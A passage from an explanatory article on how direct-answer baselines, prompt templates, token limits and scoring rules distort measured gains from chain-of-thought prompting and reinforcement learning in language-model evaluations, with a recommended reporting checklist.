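Matsutani and colleagues found similar improvements on less artificial tasks, again when the models answered immediately. They tested Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models on solving ARC-AGI grid puzzles, choosing the next action on a website, and finding a legal move in the board game Othello. The demonstrations came from other puzzles, websites and games.

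The puzzle results call for some caution. The researchers counted the share of correct cells because the models rarely solved a whole puzzle. Copying the input grid unchanged would score 51.4% on ARC-AGI-1 and 57.2% on ARC-AGI-2, so a model could improve its score a good deal just by learning what an answer usually looks like.

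## How to read a published prompting baseline

Papers on prompting often call their baseline "standard", "direct" or "zero-shot" prompting, but these labels don't show whether the model reasoned before answering. Ariel and colleagues surveyed published claims that a technique helps some models more than others, and found 20 papers with a direct-answer baseline. By their count, only four of these constrained the answer to prevent the model from writing out its reasoning first.

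### Five ways to get a direct answer

The survey gives the source of each paper's direct answers, and the 20 papers fall into five groups:

| How the evaluator got the direct answer | Papers | Room to reason first | Likely effect on the gain from chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the probabilities of the answer options | 1 | None | Reasoning does not shrink it |
| Ending the prompt with an answer cue | 3 | Little for a base model, plenty for a chat model | Too small for chat models |
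| Showing answer-only examples | 4 | Some, but models rarely use it | Slightly too small |
| Asking for only the answer | 6 | Plenty | Too small, depending on the model and the wording |
| Giving the question or task alone | 6 | Plenty | Much too small, above all in arithmetic |

Brown and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3, compared the probabilities of the answer options on some tasks and let the model write freely on others. When only option probabilities are compared, the model writes nothing, so the baseline contains no written reasoning. But this method always produces a valid answer, whereas a chain-of-thought reply may end without one, so the comparison can still understate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

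The four constrained baselines appear to be this one and the three with answer cues. Kojima and colleagues' cue opened the model's reply, which left no room for steps. Xu and colleagues (2024) used the much looser cue "A:" to test re-reading, a technique that repeats the question in the prompt. They found it helped consistently, except in a few cases with ChatGPT. A chat model can write a full solution after "A:", so ChatGPT may already have been reasoning in the baseline, which would reduce the benefit of re-reading.

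Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used answer-only examples as their baseline on BIG-Bench Hard and found that chain-of-thought helped larger models more and did not help the smaller InstructGPT models. Unprompted reasoning should bias this kind of baseline only slightly, because those models probably seldom reasoned unprompted and newer ones rarely do after answer-only examples. But if the chain-of-thought prompt has no examples, the baseline's examples give it a formatting advantage, which makes the gain from chain-of-thought look smaller.

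Preet and colleagues (2026) asked models for only the answer and found that switching reasoning on added between 2.10 and 12.74 points, depending on the model. The model that gained 2.10 points may hardly need to reason, or it may have reasoned in its baseline too. The lengths of its baseline replies would help show which.

Khan (2025) used the question alone as a baseline and found that a constrained form of chain-of-thought helped GPT-4o but not GPT-5. Khan recommended simpler prompts for capable models. That may be good advice for users, but GPT-5 reasons before it replies, so the result does not show that it needs reasoning less. Ariel and colleagues' panel shows how uninformative this kind of baseline can be. On GSM8K, switching from a prompt with no instruction about working to forced answers reversed the order of 49.8% of model pairs, about as many as if the two rankings were unrelated.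 The figure was 16.3% when the original prompt forbade any working.

The count of four is approximate. Liu, Geng and colleagues, who studied tasks on which models do worse when they write out steps, are in the group that asked for only the answer, but they also limited direct answers to 10 tokens on at least two tasks. Xu and colleagues' cue may have constrained ChatGPT very little. Either way, most of the 20 baselines were open. Nearly all the papers used a single wording for each condition.

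### Claims about size and capability

Kojima and colleagues reported that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues re-tested this on eight series of models, each from one family and generation, by checking whether the gain rose with the number of parameters:

| Benchmark | Gain rose with size, requested baseline | Gain rose with size, forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 series | 3 of 8 series |
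| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 series | 4 of 8 series |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 series | 8 of 8 series |

The claim holds fairly well on BIG-Bench Hard. On MATH-500 it holds only with requested answers, and on GSM8K the results look like chance. Wei and colleagues' finding that chain-of-thought hurts the smallest models rarely held. The smallest model lost accuracy in at most three of the eight series on any benchmark, with either baseline.

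Ariel and colleagues also tested whether more capable models gain more, whatever their size. They fitted a line across models relating each gain to the accuracy of its own baseline. They took the gain and the accuracy from different prompt templates, because a template on which the baseline happened to do badly would otherwise lower the accuracy and raise the gain at once. They then repeated the fit with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. These are the slopes:

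| Benchmark | Per point of baseline accuracy: requested | Per point of baseline accuracy: forced | Per index point: requested | Per index point: forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.320 | 0.343 | 0.446 | 0.683 |
| MATH-500 | 0.033 | 1.066 | 0.884 | 1.160 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.325 | 0.823 | 0.570 | 1.038 |

On MATH-500, when answers were forced, models with 10 points higher accuracy gained about 10.7 points more from chain-of-thought. When answers were requested, models with 10 points higher accuracy gained only 0.3 points more. An evaluator who requested answers would conclude that strong and weak models benefit about equally from chain-of-thought.

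Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale. Unprompted reasoning raises a model's requested accuracy and lowers its gain over that accuracy, which automatically flattens the slope. The index avoids this because it is the same for both baselines. With the index, the slope was still lower for requested answers on all three benchmarks, but only the difference on BIG-Bench Hard was clearly larger than chance would explain. The requested baseline therefore probably understates the advantage of stronger models, but on mathematics the amount is uncertain.

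The results for size follow a different pattern, since the gain on MATH-500 rose with size in more series when answers were requested than when they were forced. Counting series does not measure how steeply the gain rises, and comparing models within a generation leaves out the differences between old and new models.

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought helps symbolic tasks more than others, and this claim held with both baselines in Ariel and colleagues' data. The algorithmic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard gained 14.5 points more than the language tasks when compared with requested answers, and 18.2 points more when compared with forced ones. This comparison is safer than one between models because the same models answer both kinds of question. The difference is also large, and the bias in the requested baseline makes it look smaller.

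### The cost of choosing by the wrong baseline

With their panel, Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that can use chain-of-thought for only a third of its models and wants to choose those that gain most. They checked the results on new prompt templates.

If the team chose models by their gains over forced answers but then ran them with ordinary requests, the mismatch lowered the gain per chosen model by 8.80 points on GSM8K, 13.08 on MATH-500 and 2.98 on BIG-Bench Hard. The loss on MATH-500 was nearly a quarter of the 56.01 points that the best possible third of models gained there. The opposite mismatch lowered the gain by only 2.42 to 3.00 points on these benchmarks.

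The difference makes sense because a model that nearly always reasons when asked for an answer can have a large gain from chain-of-thought over forced answers. The team would choose that model, then find that chain-of-thought adds little to its ordinary replies. But a model with a large gain over requested answers usually has a large gain over forced answers too.

Changing only the wording of the request can also lower scores. Choosing models with one wording and running them with another lowered scores by 3.76 points per chosen model on GSM8K, but by only 0.13 on MATH-500.

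The baseline matters less if the team only wants to know whether each model gains enough to be worth the expense. With cutoffs of 2, 5 and 10 points, switching between the two baselines changed the decision for 3% to 16% of models, because most models gained more than 10 points.

A team that knows only the gains over forced answers can multiply each gain by 1 − w. This reduced the gap to the best possible choice from 13.2 to 0.8 points on MATH-500 and from 9.8 to 2.4 on GSM8K. Measuring w takes little compute, since on mathematics 50 questions gave almost the same values as the full run.

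A team that does not yet know how it will run its models can use a split pilot, a small trial that divides the baseline questions between the two methods:

1. Every model answers the same 100 questions with chain-of-thought.
2. Every model answers 50 of those questions again in the requested baseline and the other 50 in the forced baseline. The division is the same for all models.
3. The team subtracts the combined baseline accuracy from the accuracy with chain-of-thought and chooses the models with the largest differences.

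Apart from chance differences between the two halves, the estimate equals chain-of-thought accuracy minus the average of requested and forced accuracy. If two models both have 90% chain-of-thought accuracy and 50% forced accuracy, but requested accuracy is 54% for the first and 82% for the second, their split estimates are 38 and 24 points. The first model's estimate is higher, but the second's is still well above the 8-point gain found by comparing chain-of-thought with requested accuracy alone.

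Ariel and colleagues compared trials by their loss under whichever way of running the models turned out worse. On GSM8K, the split pilot's loss was 1.83 points per chosen model, compared with 2.78 for the better of the two ordinary trials. The split pilot also did better on the other three benchmarks, including HotpotQA, where multiplying by 1 − w had not helped. A team that already knows how it will run its models should use the matching baseline for the whole trial.

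### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

A table in a model announcement can have a similar problem if its scores come from different prompting methods. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a score of 90.0% on MMLU. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) called it the first model to outperform human experts, whose score the benchmark's creators had estimated at 89.8%.

The score came from CoT@32, a method described in *Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023). The model writes 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agree on an answer, that answer counts; otherwise, the evaluator uses the answer the model gives by greedy decoding without chain-of-thought. The developers set the required level of agreement using separate validation questions.

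Their results table also includes scores for a prompt with five examples:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT@32 | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 points |
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 points |

In their text, Anil and colleagues compare Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4%. The 3.6-point lead reflects differences in both model and prompting method, and each model scores higher than the other under one of the two methods.

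The gains are also hard to compare. CoT@32 added 6.3 points for Gemini Ultra and 0.9 for GPT-4, but Google measured GPT-4's 87.29% and took its 86.4% baseline from OpenAI, so different prompts or scoring could have affected GPT-4's gain. CoT@32 combines written reasoning with voting, so Gemini Ultra's 6.3-point gain does not measure the effect of reasoning alone.

The GSM8K scores in the same table are even harder to compare. Gemini Ultra's 94.4% came from a majority vote over 32 replies, GPT-4's 92.0% from fine-tuning and five worked examples, and Claude 2's 88.0% from a prompt with no examples. The text describes the 92% as the result of "the same prompting technique" as Gemini Ultra's, which the table contradicts. Still, the table lists a method for nearly every score, so readers can tell which scores are comparable.

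### Settings behind reasoning scores in 2025

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind published AIME 2024 scores for 21 open-weight models. The developers used at least seven evaluation programs, as well as their own code. Maximum reply lengths ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the scores were averages of 1 to 64 runs. Temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, ranged from 0 to 0.7.

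These settings can change a score considerably. Changing only the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers moved it by up to 8 points on AIME 2024, where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues say the evaluation program generally changes scores by 1 to 2 points. In their comparison, though, one model scored 26.6% with both programs, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. That 4.5-point gap is little more than one question, so it may be chance.

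The best prompt format depended on the model. Instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat template, but the Qwen2.5-Math base models can do better without one. So using the same prompt for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison.

### Reinforcement learning against a weak baseline

A low starting score can make training look more effective, as it can a prompting technique. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that most had understated the model's accuracy before training. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly evaluated. The likely causes of the understated scores included unsuitable prompt formats and temperatures, short token limits and poor answer extraction.

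*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 by 28.8 points when training rewarded correct answers and by 21.4 points when the rewards were random. The paper put the untrained model at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain would be about 14 points with correct rewards and about 6 with random ones.

This recalculation has a weakness, because a better evaluation might have raised the trained model's score too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by training the model themselves. They found that most of its apparent improvement on MATH-500 only brought it up to the score the untrained model reached without a chat template.

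Including an example in the prompt can achieve much of the same effect as training on it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting the single training problem in the prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500. It also concludes that part of the gain from training on that problem comes from fixing the model's formatting, but that training brings further improvements that the prompt alone does not.

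Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, and it scored 79.4% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation. The table compares that result with scores for the untrained model:

| How the untrained model was prompted | MATH-500 score | Apparent gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0% | 79.4 points |
| Qwen template | 50.6% | 28.8 points |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation | 64.3% | 15.1 points |
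| Question only | 69.0% | 10.4 points |
| One example in the prompt | 75.4% | 4.0 points |

Only the 15.1-point gain comes from two scores measured in the same evaluation. That gain is substantial, so weak baselines do not explain all of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found significant gains for other models trained from Qwen base models, but few for models that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

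Memorised questions distort baselines in the opposite direction. A model that has memorised an answer can give it without written steps, which raises the direct score and makes chain-of-thought look less useful. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly.

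### What a report should state

Ariel and colleagues recommend stating how the direct answer was obtained and giving each model's w. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend publishing the code, prompts and outputs, and using at least ten runs on small benchmarks. Together with the problems described above, this suggests a short list:

- The exact prompt for every condition, including the chat template, any examples and the position of any answer cue.
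- How the evaluator obtained the direct answer, and whether anything prevented the model from writing more.
- The lengths of the baseline replies, or w and its cutoff, for each model.
- The scoring rule, and the share of replies in which it found no answer.
- The reasoning setting, and any count of hidden thinking tokens.
- The token limit for each condition, and the share of replies that reached it.

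The scoring rule can affect a reported score more than the prompting technique does. In Ariel and colleagues' chain-of-thought condition on BIG-Bench Hard, one model scored 77.1 points higher under content scoring than under strict scoring.

Token limits can make reasoning look harmful. With thinking on and a limit of 30,720 tokens, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached the limit on 42.2% of GSM8K questions and scored 55.3%. With thinking off and a chain-of-thought prompt, it scored 96.3%. Across eight models, lowering the limit for thinking from 30,720 to 3,072 tokens cut average accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.5% to 51.7%.

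### Judging a paper that leaves these out

A paper that omits reply lengths usually still describes its prompt, which gives a first estimate of w. On GSM8K, w averaged 100% across Ariel and colleagues' panel when the prompt gave no instruction about working, 43% when it asked for only the answer, 33% when it forbade showing working, and 4% when it included answer-only examples. Individual models differ so much that these averages can show only whether a large distortion is likely.

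A reader can then reverse the correction and estimate the gain over forced answers:

gain over forced answers ≈ reported gain ÷ (1 − w)

A reported gain of 3 points would correspond to 6 points if w were 50%, and to 15 points if it were 80%. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, the reported gain was 2.7 points and w was 79%, which gives an estimate of 12.9 points. The measured gain was 16.0 points. The formula is therefore rough even where it works well, and it is undefined when w is 100%.

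If direct replies cost nearly as much or take nearly as long as chain-of-thought replies, the model probably reasoned in both conditions. It almost certainly did if its thinking mode is always on. A baseline score well below chance on a multiple-choice test suggests that answer extraction failed, which inflates the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

A large gain over an open baseline is good evidence that written steps help, unless formatting explains the gain. Any reasoning in the baseline could only have made the gain smaller. A small gain on mathematics is not evidence for or against this. Rankings of models by their gains need the most caution.

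If a paper's outputs are published, readers can check its baseline directly. Sprague and colleagues released every prompt and reply from their experiments, so anyone can count the long replies among the direct answers without rerunning the models.
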